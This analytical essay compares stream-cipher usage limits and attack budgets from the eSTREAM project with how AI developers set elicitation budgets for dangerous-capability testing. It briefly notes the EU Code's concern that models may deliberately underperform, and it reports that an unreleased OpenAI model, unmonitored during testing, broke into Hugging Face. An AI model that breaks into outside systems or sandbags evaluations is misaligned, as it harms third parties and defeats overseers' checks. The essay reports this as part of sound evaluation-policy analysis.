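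With LEX v2, the limit turns a near-certain event into a very unlikely one. Englund, Hell and Johansson pointed out that two LEX keystreams under the same key can fall into step, so that one becomes a shifted copy of the other. With N nonces there are about N²/2 pairs of streams. If each stream has B blocks, there are about 2B ways to line up a pair, and each produces a match with probability 2^-128. The chance of a match somewhere is therefore about

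BN² / 2^128.

At LEX's limits of N = 2^32 and B = 2^9, this is 2^(9+64−128) = 2^-55, or about one in 36 quadrillion. To make a match likely, the user would have to use about 190 million times the permitted number of nonces. But Babbage and colleagues did not select LEX, and one reason they gave was that its usage rules, including this limit, were the most restrictive of all the finalists'.

NLS v2, whose designers included Rose and Hawkes, is a closer case. Cho and Pieprzyk found a distinguisher that needs around 2^74 words of keystream (Bernstein's list gives 2^77.6). Bernstein lists the cipher as unbroken under a limit of 2^64 bits per key. He adds that even with 2^64 bytes, eight times the limit, the distinguisher would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding.

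That estimate looks too low, because a distinguisher weakens gradually as the data shrinks. NLS v2 has four-byte words, so 2^64 bytes are 2^62 words, 2^12 times fewer than the attack needs. By the inverse-square rule, 2^12 times less data shrinks the signal by only 2^6 relative to chance variation, from about one standard deviation to one sixty-fourth of one. If each word supplies one sample, the advantage is about 0.6%, meaning the test gives the right answer 50.3% of the time.

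No attacker would bother with such a test, but it does better than brute force, which for a similar amount of work would find a 128-bit key with probability about 2^-66. Even one chance in a billion is far better than that. A usage limit therefore reduces a distinguisher's advantage without making the distinguisher useless under the strict definition. Somebody still has to judge whether the remaining advantage is negligible, and Rose and Hawkes wanted cryptographers to make that kind of judgement openly.

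The eSTREAM committee considered more than the limit when it judged NLS v2. Babbage and colleagues thought the distinguishers were impractical, but they wrote that these "appear to undercut the stated security goal of the cipher" and doubted that the cipher had a substantial security margin. The committee left NLS v2 out of the portfolio because of these concerns and because its speed was unimpressive next to the other finalists'.

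The committee also disagreed with Bernstein about who has to follow usage rules. Wu and Preneel had found an attack on the cipher Phelix that recovers the key if nonces repeat, which the specification forbids. The committee eliminated Phelix, arguing that attackers "are not usually bound by usage rules". Bernstein answered that this confuses the attacker with the sender. The sender chooses the nonces, and if an attacker repeats one, the receiver discards the packet. A data limit works the same way, since only the legitimate user can produce more keystream. His answer holds for any system that enforces its rules, but the committee was thinking of systems that might not.

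### A limit set after the attack

Dragon's documentation stated its limit before anyone attacked the cipher, whereas Achterbahn's limits came later. Its designers, Gammel, Göttfert and Kniffler, had withdrawn two versions after attacks when they published a third, Achterbahn-128/80, in June 2006. It had variants with 80-bit and 128-bit keys and allowed up to 2^63 bits of keystream from one key and IV. Hell and Johansson (2007), in *Cryptanalysis of Achterbahn-128/80*, recovered the key of both variants from less keystream than the maximum, which they give as 2^64 bits. Naya-Plasencia improved on their method in a paper also titled *Cryptanalysis of Achterbahn-128/80*.

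At a two-day workshop that opened on 31 January 2007, the designers called Hell and Johansson's work "a good-for-nothing paper" but proposed much lower limits. Before the workshop ended, Naya-Plasencia had presented attacks that fit within the new limits too. She published them in *Cryptanalysis of Achterbahn-128/80 with a New Keystream Limitation* (2007). The table gives each limit and the work her best attack within it requires.

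| Limit proposed | Achterbahn-80: limit | Achterbahn-80: attack | Achterbahn-128: limit | Achterbahn-128: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 2^63 bits | 2^61 | 2^63 bits | 2^80.58 |
| Early 2007 | 2^52 bits | 2^67 | 2^56 bits | 2^104 |
| May 2007 | 2^44 bits | None known in 2008 | 2^44 bits | None known in 2008 |

The last limit followed a closer study of the attack method, *On the frame length of Achterbahn-128/80*, by two of the designers, Gottfert and Gammel. On the cipher's website, *The Achterbahn Stream Cipher*, Gammel also gives the change in a note beside the unchanged 2006 specification. The permitted output had fallen from about an exabyte to about two terabytes in eleven months. The eSTREAM committee dropped Achterbahn because of the attacks.

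Bernstein accepts limits of this kind, recording the new figure and judging the cipher by it just as he does when the limit was there from the start. This makes sense if a cipher with a new limit is a new proposal, like any other repaired design. His *Notes on the ECRYPT Stream Cipher project (eSTREAM)* gives the cases for and against allowing repairs. Grain supports allowing them, because its first version had a mistake and its second became one of the most admired hardware ciphers in the project. ABC supports the case against, because its designers repaired it twice and cryptanalysts broke it three times, with effort they could have spent on ciphers that needed no repair.

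Designers can therefore legitimately set a new limit for a cipher that nobody yet relies on, but doing so does not answer an attack on the old version. Hell and Johansson had attacked Achterbahn as its designers specified it. If people had been using the cipher, some could already have produced too much output while following the original rules, and a note on a website would not have protected that output.

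When a limit was set also affects how much confidence it deserves. If designers set a limit just below what the latest attack requires, it shows only that they know of that attack. Achterbahn's second set of limits lasted less than two days. The designers of Py answered a distinguisher that needed 2^73 nonces by pointing out that users must not take more than 2^64 bytes from one key. Within months, Wu and Preneel found the repeated keystreams, which required only 2^23 nonces, and the designers withdrew the cipher.

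A limit set before an attack is found can also leave too little margin. The specification of WG v2 allows 2^45 bits of keystream, and Rønjom and Helleseth described an attack that needs 2^45.2, about 15% more. By Bernstein's rule the attack doesn't work, so he lists WG v2 as unbroken. The committee eliminated it, partly because a user who went slightly over the limit would lose all protection. For someone choosing a cipher, the size of the margin is more useful to know than whether the limit came first. The best attack on Dragon needs at least 2^87 times as much keystream as its limit allows, compared with 1.15 times for WG v2.

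### Brute force at equal cost

An attack that respects the data limit must also beat Bernstein's baseline, a brute-force search with the same resources. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a resource. Cryptanalysts often count only the steps of an attack, but memory and moving data within a large machine also cost money.

By this test Bernstein rejects several attacks that others had accepted. The attack on the first version of Achterbahn, which had an 80-bit key, takes 2^73 steps, compared with 2^80 key tests for brute force, but it also needs 2^40 bits of memory. If a key-testing circuit takes up as much space as a million bits of memory, a brute-force machine of the same size would have about a million circuits and could search all 2^80 keys in the time of 2^60 tests. Even if each test took a thousand steps, the search would finish in 2^70 steps, one-eighth of the attack's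 time. Bernstein raises the same objection to the later Achterbahn attacks, so in his view the designers may have lowered their limits unnecessarily.

The choice of unit alone can determine whether an attack counts as a break. Hell and Johansson attacked Edon80, another cipher with an 80-bit key, in 2^69 "simple operations". The cipher's designers replied that each of these operations takes more work than 2^11 key tests. If they were right, the attack takes more work than 2^80 key tests and is no better than brute force. Bernstein could not settle the question, because the paper doesn't make clear what a simple operation is.

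Even if an attack passes the test, the cipher may not deserve to be called "broken". Bernstein sees no natural place to draw the line. If 2^79 key tests is not a break of a cipher with an 80-bit key, he asks whether 2^78, 2^75 or 2^64 would be. If 2^75 is a break, he asks about another cipher that takes 2^80 tests to search but whose tests are a hundred times faster. His tables therefore mostly give numbers instead of verdicts. A cipher has "B-bit security" if the best known attack takes about as much effort as 2^B key tests. He reserves "broken" for attacks that take less effort than 2^64 key tests.

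He chose this threshold as a concession to colleagues who trust 80-bit keys, but he expects cryptographers to find even 128 bits "uncomfortably risky" one day. A machine with a billion circuits, each testing a billion keys a second, could test 2^64 keys in 18 seconds and 2^80 in two weeks. A cipher can therefore avoid being classed as broken even though an attacker with such a machine could find its key in days.

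### SOSEMANUK and Grain v1

On the same machine, the 2^226-step attack on SOSEMANUK would take more than 10^42 years if each step took as long as testing a key. SOSEMANUK with a 256-bit key would still fail NESSIE's rule, because a key search takes even longer. The designers replied that they had never claimed more than 128-bit security, whatever the key length. Bernstein lists 226-bit security for 256-bit keys and 128-bit for 128-bit keys, and regards the key length that eSTREAM required as safe. The committee selected the cipher and credited it with a "very considerable margin for security".

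Later attacks closed most of the gap between the key length and the claimed security level. *The eSTREAM Portfolio in 2012* (Cid, Robshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports attacks with complexities of 2^176, then 2^148 and finally 2^135.7. SOSEMANUK stayed in the portfolio because none of these is below 2^128. The claimed level sets how much computation the designers are prepared to defend against, as the usage limit does for data. They do not promise more than 128-bit security, even with a 256-bit key. A cipher with a cautious claim can therefore survive attacks that would defeat a more ambitious claim.

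Grain v1 had no such room. De Cannière, Küçük and Preneel found an attack twice as fast as brute force on its 80-bit key, leaving 79-bit security. Under a rule that counts every improvement on brute force, this is a break, although it only shortens the two-week search to one week. Babbage and colleagues called the security margin "very tight" but still selected Grain v1. De Cannière and Preneel, who had helped find the attack, were among them, and Preneel had also been the lead author of NESSIE's final report. In five years, the field's most prominent evaluators had become willing to recommend a cipher despite an attack faster than key search.

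Grain v1's record since then gives them some support. According to Cid and colleagues, it was still in the portfolio in 2012, though further attacks had by then led its designers to replace the version with a 128-bit key. In April 2008 the committee counted the lack of results against F-FCSR-H in its favour, but by September Hell and Johansson had found a very fast attack, and the committee removed the cipher from the portfolio. In this small sample, a known but infeasible attack was a poor predictor of which cipher would fail first.

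### Agreement and disagreement with Rose and Hawkes

Bernstein agrees with Rose and Hawkes on most of the cases that started the argument. Both sides compare the data an attack needs with the data an attacker can get, and neither thinks the key length settles the matter. If SNOW had come with a limit of 2^64 bits per key, Bernstein would have dismissed the distinguisher that needs 2^95 words, as Rose and Hawkes did.

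Rose and Hawkes judge a distinguisher by how much data an attacker could collect in practice, while Bernstein uses the limit set by the designer. Under Bernstein's rule, a distinguisher that needs 2^50 bytes is not an attack on LEX, which allows about 2^46 bytes per key. It would be an attack on a cipher that allows 2^64 bytes, even if no user ever encrypted close to a petabyte. The rule gives a definite answer, but the designer can change that answer by changing the limit. For example, the published attacks break Achterbahn-80 if the limit is 2^52 bits but not if it is 2^44, although the cipher is the same.

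The rule also works only if someone states a limit. AES in counter mode becomes distinguishable after roughly 2^64 blocks, so the standard definition requires a limit below that. Bernstein lists AES as having 128-bit security and mentions no limit. Rose and Hawkes could fairly cite this as a case where even a strict judge relies on what is physically plausible.

The deeper disagreement is over weak distinguishers that an attacker can run within the limits. Rose and Hawkes consider these harmless. Bernstein counts them as breaks because they let an observer confirm a guess, and his argument is better. A user can judge from the amount of data needed whether an attack can happen, but not what an observer could learn from it about a message with only two likely contents.

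## The view that AI should be tested with the resources a realistic attacker has

A cipher designer can publish a limit on keystream, but a language model has no comparable number of queries that marks the end of normal use. AI developers instead describe an attacker and try to test the model with the resources that attacker would have. OpenAI takes this approach in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The company designs its evaluations to approximate the "full capability" that an attacker described in its threat model could get out of the AI.

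A threat model describes who might use an AI model to cause severe harm, and how. The adversary's resources set the upper limit on "full capability." Otherwise there would be no limit, because unlimited sampling would eventually get a dangerous answer out of almost any model.

### What the testers assume the attacker has

OpenAI bases its test conditions on what such an adversary could obtain. Customers can pay for a product's strongest settings, so the testers use them. They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, training one if necessary. If the model could refuse during the capability test, a low score might mean that it lacked the ability or that it declined to use it. In effect, the testers assume that the attacker already has a working jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, much as cryptographers let an attacker choose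 the IVs. OpenAI assesses separately whether its safeguards would stop attackers who look for jailbreaks.

The testers also use the best scaffolds available at the time, and OpenAI says it aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to manage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training. Few novices could build a good scaffold, but thousands could download one that a skilled person has published, so testing with a good scaffold can be realistic for this threat model too.

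Whether testers should fine-tune a model depends on how the company will release it. OpenAI, for example, says testers should do so if it plans to release the weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further without being monitored. The same model can therefore cross a threshold under one release plan but not another, just as whether Achterbahn-80 is broken depends on its usage limit.

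Other developers have made similar commitments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as a shared feature. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required evidence that researchers could not get useful results even with enough resources to extrapolate to what a realistic attacker could do. Those resources included scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic also assumed that someone might steal the weights, so it considered fine-tuning even for models it did not plan to release. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework emphasized likely use. Its testers would add scaffolding and other aids so that the results covered the systems people would probably build with the model.

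### The European rule

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out a similar rule in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Its appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to match, at a minimum, both the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario and the model's expected use, for example by giving the model the same tools as the products that will contain it. The appendix also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

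The required effort is therefore the greatest of what attackers could do, what ordinary users will do, and what the best evaluators already do. A company can't justify a weak test by assuming a weak attacker. If the scenario involves a government with better techniques than any published evaluation uses, the company has to match those techniques.

Samwald and colleagues also say that companies must give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Before putting a model on the market, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report describing how it elicited the model and what resources its evaluation teams had.

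### A margin for later improvements

A realistic attacker may get the model months after it was tested, when better scaffolds are available and many other people have found ways to improve its performance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, raised this problem with the framework's first version, which OpenAI published in December 2023. He argued that no small team, however skilled, can elicit everything that people on the internet will elicit after release, so developers need to set their thresholds with a safety margin.

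METR built this view into an example evaluation protocol it published in 2024. Evaluators make a reasonable effort to elicit the model's abilities, then add a safety margin for what others could achieve later with moderate improvements. Samwald and colleagues adopt the same idea, with a safety margin that has to allow for both inadequate elicitation and improvements made after the assessment.

OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation as a lower bound and applies a margin when the evidence is unclear. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, the company reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so again with a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced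 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest threshold, for cybersecurity. It tightened security before it had a firm answer. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold, given the right tools and access. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the tighter security by more than three weeks.

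A safety margin is harder to assess for AI than for a cipher. Comparing the keystream each attack needs with the keystream each cipher allows shows that Dragon has a far larger margin than WG v2. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but gives no unit for measuring it.

### The case for a realistic budget

People who favour realistic budgets can point to the expense of responding to an alarm. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the first warning about Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. It estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds about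 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The expense is reasonable if an attacker could do what the testers did. Otherwise it buys no protection, and staff may take the next alarm less seriously.

With a large enough budget, the test would flag every model as dangerous and no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones, just as NESSIE's rule could not separate SNOW from AES in counter mode.

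Whether an expensive success counts as a new danger also depends on the attacker's alternatives. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if, among other conditions, it could lead to harm that people can't already cause with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Suppose each attempt to break into a certain network costs $20 and the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so a success costs $200,000 on average. If a criminal contractor would do the job for $50,000, an attacker with $200,000 has no reason to use the model, and a success found at that cost doesn't reveal a new danger. This comparison slightly understates the danger from the model, because a contractor may refuse the job or go to the police.

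Evaluators also have limited time and money. OpenAI notes that it releases models more often than it used to, so it runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and uses slower methods, such as laboratory studies and expert testing, to check those tests. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks five times each, at 50 million tokens per run, would use 25 billion tokens, which costs $25,000 at a dollar per million. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs per task, which would cost $15 million. Most of that money might do more good spent on new scenarios or better tools.

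This last argument is weaker than the others because it justifies not looking for very rare successes, but doesn't justify dismissing one that evaluators have already found.

A realistic budget also has to cover more than money. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill at applying elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to computing power. Knowledge of the subject affects whether an attacker can write a good prompt and recognise a good answer. So a novice and an expert who each have a million tokens don't have the same budget in practice, and a test that matches only their spending will overestimate the novice or underestimate the expert.

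### An attacker without numbers

The main objection to this view is that developers rarely quantify the resources they assume an attacker has. OpenAI's elicitation rule doesn't specify a number of attempts, tokens or dollars, although the company does quantify harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The EU Code gives a figure of 20 business days, but this is for the evaluators' time, not how long an attacker might persist.

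The missing figures can change the result. Suppose two evaluators both test for "a well-funded criminal group", and a model succeeds at a task once in 100,000 attempts. One evaluator assumes the group could make 1,000 attempts, which gives about a 1% chance of seeing a success. The other allows a million attempts and is almost certain to see one. Both have followed the rule, but the first will probably report a null result and the second will report a dangerous capability.

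The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's appendix. It records that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some weapons-related tests, counted a success if any of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts have about a 97% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs half the time, but only about a 5% chance of revealing one that occurs once in a hundred attempts. Whether five is enough depends on how many attempts a realistic attacker would make.

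Vagueness in these frameworks matters more as new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) examines what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to do, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If a framework describes the attacker only in words, an outsider can confirm that the company ran a test but can't check that the test was as demanding as the company promised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly objects that OpenAI generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and concludes from this that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

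Developers could reply that a figure would soon be out of date. A limit of ten million tokens might match what a criminal group can afford one year and be far too low the next, while the phrase "a well-funded criminal group" would not need revising. This is a good reason to review the figure often or state it in dollars, but not to leave it out.

Secrecy is a better reason, because an attacker who knew exactly how far the testers had gone would know how much further to go. The Code partly solves this problem by having companies report their elicitation to the AI Office, which can keep the details confidential. The Office can then compare the resources the testers used with its own estimate of what attackers could use, although the Code does not require companies to provide such an estimate.

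Developers might also argue that the exact budget matters little because their testers have advantages many attackers would lack, namely a model that doesn't refuse and the best scaffolds available. These advantages make each attempt more likely to succeed, but an attacker can still make many more attempts than the testers did. Without a figure for attempts, nobody can tell whether the advantages make up for the testers' smaller number of attempts.

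### Usage limits and threat models

A cipher's usage limit and an AI developer's threat model both set the conditions under which a finding counts, but the usage limit is easier for other people to apply. Anyone who has read LEX's specification can work out whether a distinguisher fits within the cipher's limit. A researcher who gets a dangerous result from a model after 100,000 attempts can't tell from OpenAI's framework whether the result counts, because someone at OpenAI has to decide whether the adversary could have made that many attempts.

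That gives the developer a lot of discretion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, approves the threat models and also reviews the test results. Achterbahn's designers had similar power when they lowered their limits after each attack, but cryptanalysts could compare the old and new limits. A developer can privately decide that the criminals in its threat model have less money than before without changing the published description.

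A description can, however, cover conditions that no single number would capture. For a cipher, a usage limit mostly has to control the amount of output under each key and IV, but an attacker on an AI model may have little money and great expertise, or stolen weights and plenty of time. A developer could still give figures for each type of attacker, such as the number of attempts, tokens per attempt and weeks of expert work that its tests assume. This list would be longer than a cipher's usage limit, but outsiders could check it in the same way.

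### When the model is the adversary

OpenAI wrote its elicitation rule to address people who try to misuse a model. The framework also considers harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, but deals with it mainly through safeguards. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. The company was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

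The model was running on OpenAI's own computers, so a better estimate of a criminal's budget would not have helped. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework, with safeguards throughout training as well as at release. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

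The developer doesn't have to guess at this kind of adversary's resources, because it decides how many copies of the model to run, for how long and with which tools. It could therefore state the elicitation budget in figures, at least while the model stays inside the company's systems.

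## The view that a fixed budget understates what a model can do

A developer that specifies its elicitation budget exactly still learns only how the model performs at that budget. Some evaluators argue that the model's performance at ten times that budget is equally a fact about the model. They want to test over a wide range of budgets and publish the curve of success against budget, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

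### Why one test gives a lower bound

OpenAI treats any single elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It would be a lower bound even without those improvements, because one success proves that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that this much effort was not enough. Similarly, the best known attack on a cipher puts an upper limit on its security, and a better attack can lower that limit without any change to the cipher, as happened with SOBER-t32.

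A null result therefore doesn't clear a model by itself, which is why OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. Taken literally, this practice would flag every model, because no finite test excludes success at a larger budget. OpenAI avoids this by using stand-in tasks. It says some of its automated tests can help rule out a threshold, although passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached it. This makes sense if the test tasks are easier than causing the real harm, since a model that fails them is then unlikely to be capable of the harm.

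If a model's scores stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend nothing further. But the model may have failed because of the budget, so OpenAI would be treating a lower bound on its capabilities as an upper bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection, granting that evaluations give a lower bound but adding that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

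A success curve partly addresses this problem. If the score levels off well before the largest budget tested, a larger budget used in the same way probably won't change it much, and the lower bound is likely close to the ceiling. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator knows that the ceiling is higher, but not how much higher.

### Drawing the curve

Evaluators don't have to repeat a test at every budget to draw a success curve. They let each run continue to a high cap and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues write κᵢ for that number in run i, and sᵢ for the run's final score, which on most benchmarks is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With N runs, the height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

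S(t) = (1/N) × (the sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t).

Suppose a model makes five runs at a task and succeeds in three of them, after 2 million, 8 million and 40 million tokens. Its success rate rises to 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 8 million and 60% at 40 million. An evaluator who had capped the runs at 5 million tokens would have reported 20%.

### The AISI and Irregular study

Until late 2025, the choice of cap mattered less because models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. A larger budget mostly made the test more expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this has changed for cybersecurity.

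AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, a turn being one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a long run so that the run would fit within the amount of text a model can read at once.

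Larger budgets helped every generation of models, but newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the danger of a fixed budget with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. That increase would average a little over five points per doubling.

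The extra tokens were cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At AISI's average, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000, compared with $25,000 if every run used all 50 million tokens at a dollar per million.

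AISI acknowledges that the samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The study covers only cybersecurity, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

### Why the score keeps rising

In later work, AISI found a likely reason for the steady gains. It compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so an hour-long task takes roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each larger budget brings more tasks within reach. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated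 attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

The shape of a success curve therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluators chose. The same model's curve will flatten early on short tasks and keep rising on long ones.

The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so its doubling time was more than a third shorter.

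### Results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. Their main experiment used three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks, both with and without feedback on whether its answers were correct. The results for two cybersecurity benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests of a partly different set of models.

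For each of the five main benchmarks, the table shows how many percentage points the average score gained as the token budget rose from the top of the range that published evaluations commonly use to the new cap. The caps exceed the usual budgets by very different factors, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming every doubling adds the same number of points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
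|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

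McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly twice as many tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, however, the gain is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is larger there than on Humanity's Last Exam.

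The starting budget for TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens, is also large. The benchmark limits runs by time, and 7.3 million is an estimate of what a model uses in the longest time allowed, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most published runs stop much earlier. When AISI instead measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. Software tasks may therefore seem to gain little from larger budgets only because some evaluations already use large ones.

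The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also uncertain. In both cases the variation around the average gain is nearly as large as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens before the cap, a rate of one point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models that attempted AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a secret string, were still improving at 50 million.

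On HealthBench, all six models' scores had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both leveled off. The oldest seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

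This test is easy to pass. With five runs at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, a model counts as still improving if it gains just two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens. AISI provides better evidence that the rise on these tasks is real, reporting that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

A flat curve can mislead too, because it describes only one way of using the tokens. Longer runs barely raised scores on HealthBench. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate runs and checked whether any of them succeeded (scored above the median), the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Dividing the tokens this way also raised the rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and by three to six points on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, though, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten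 short runs than with one long one.

An evaluator who finds a flat curve has therefore learned roughly how far one elicitation method can go, and another may go further. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model can beat an older one at a large budget because it solves tasks the older one can't, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six of the benchmarks, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six. They were more consistent on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four.

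On three benchmarks, including the capture-the-flag tasks, the newly reached tasks were mostly the harder ones, which a small budget is most likely to cut off. McFadyen and colleagues therefore warn that a fixed budget may hide more of a model's ability as models improve.

The evidence for that warning is mixed. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models clearly gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On the other three benchmarks, the gain had little to do with a model's release date. Newer models also tended to benefit less from splitting the budget among separate runs, because they gained more from a single long run. All but one of these comparisons used six models.

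### Whether the feedback does the work

One objection is that some of these gains come from help an attacker wouldn't have. In half of the main experiment's runs, a model could keep trying until the software marked an answer correct.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the objection is largely correct. According to McFadyen and colleagues, letting the model submit more answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. The gain from a larger token budget on FrontierMath was nearly the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without (11.4).

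How the runs ended helps explain the result for Humanity's Last Exam. To avoid waste, the software stopped a run when the model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on this benchmark ended that way, and only 2% used up their tokens. With nothing to indicate that they should keep looking, the models settled on an answer and left most of the budget unused.

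The runs without feedback may still overstate the models' abilities, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. An attacker who couldn't check the answers would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and no change on SWE-Bench Pro.

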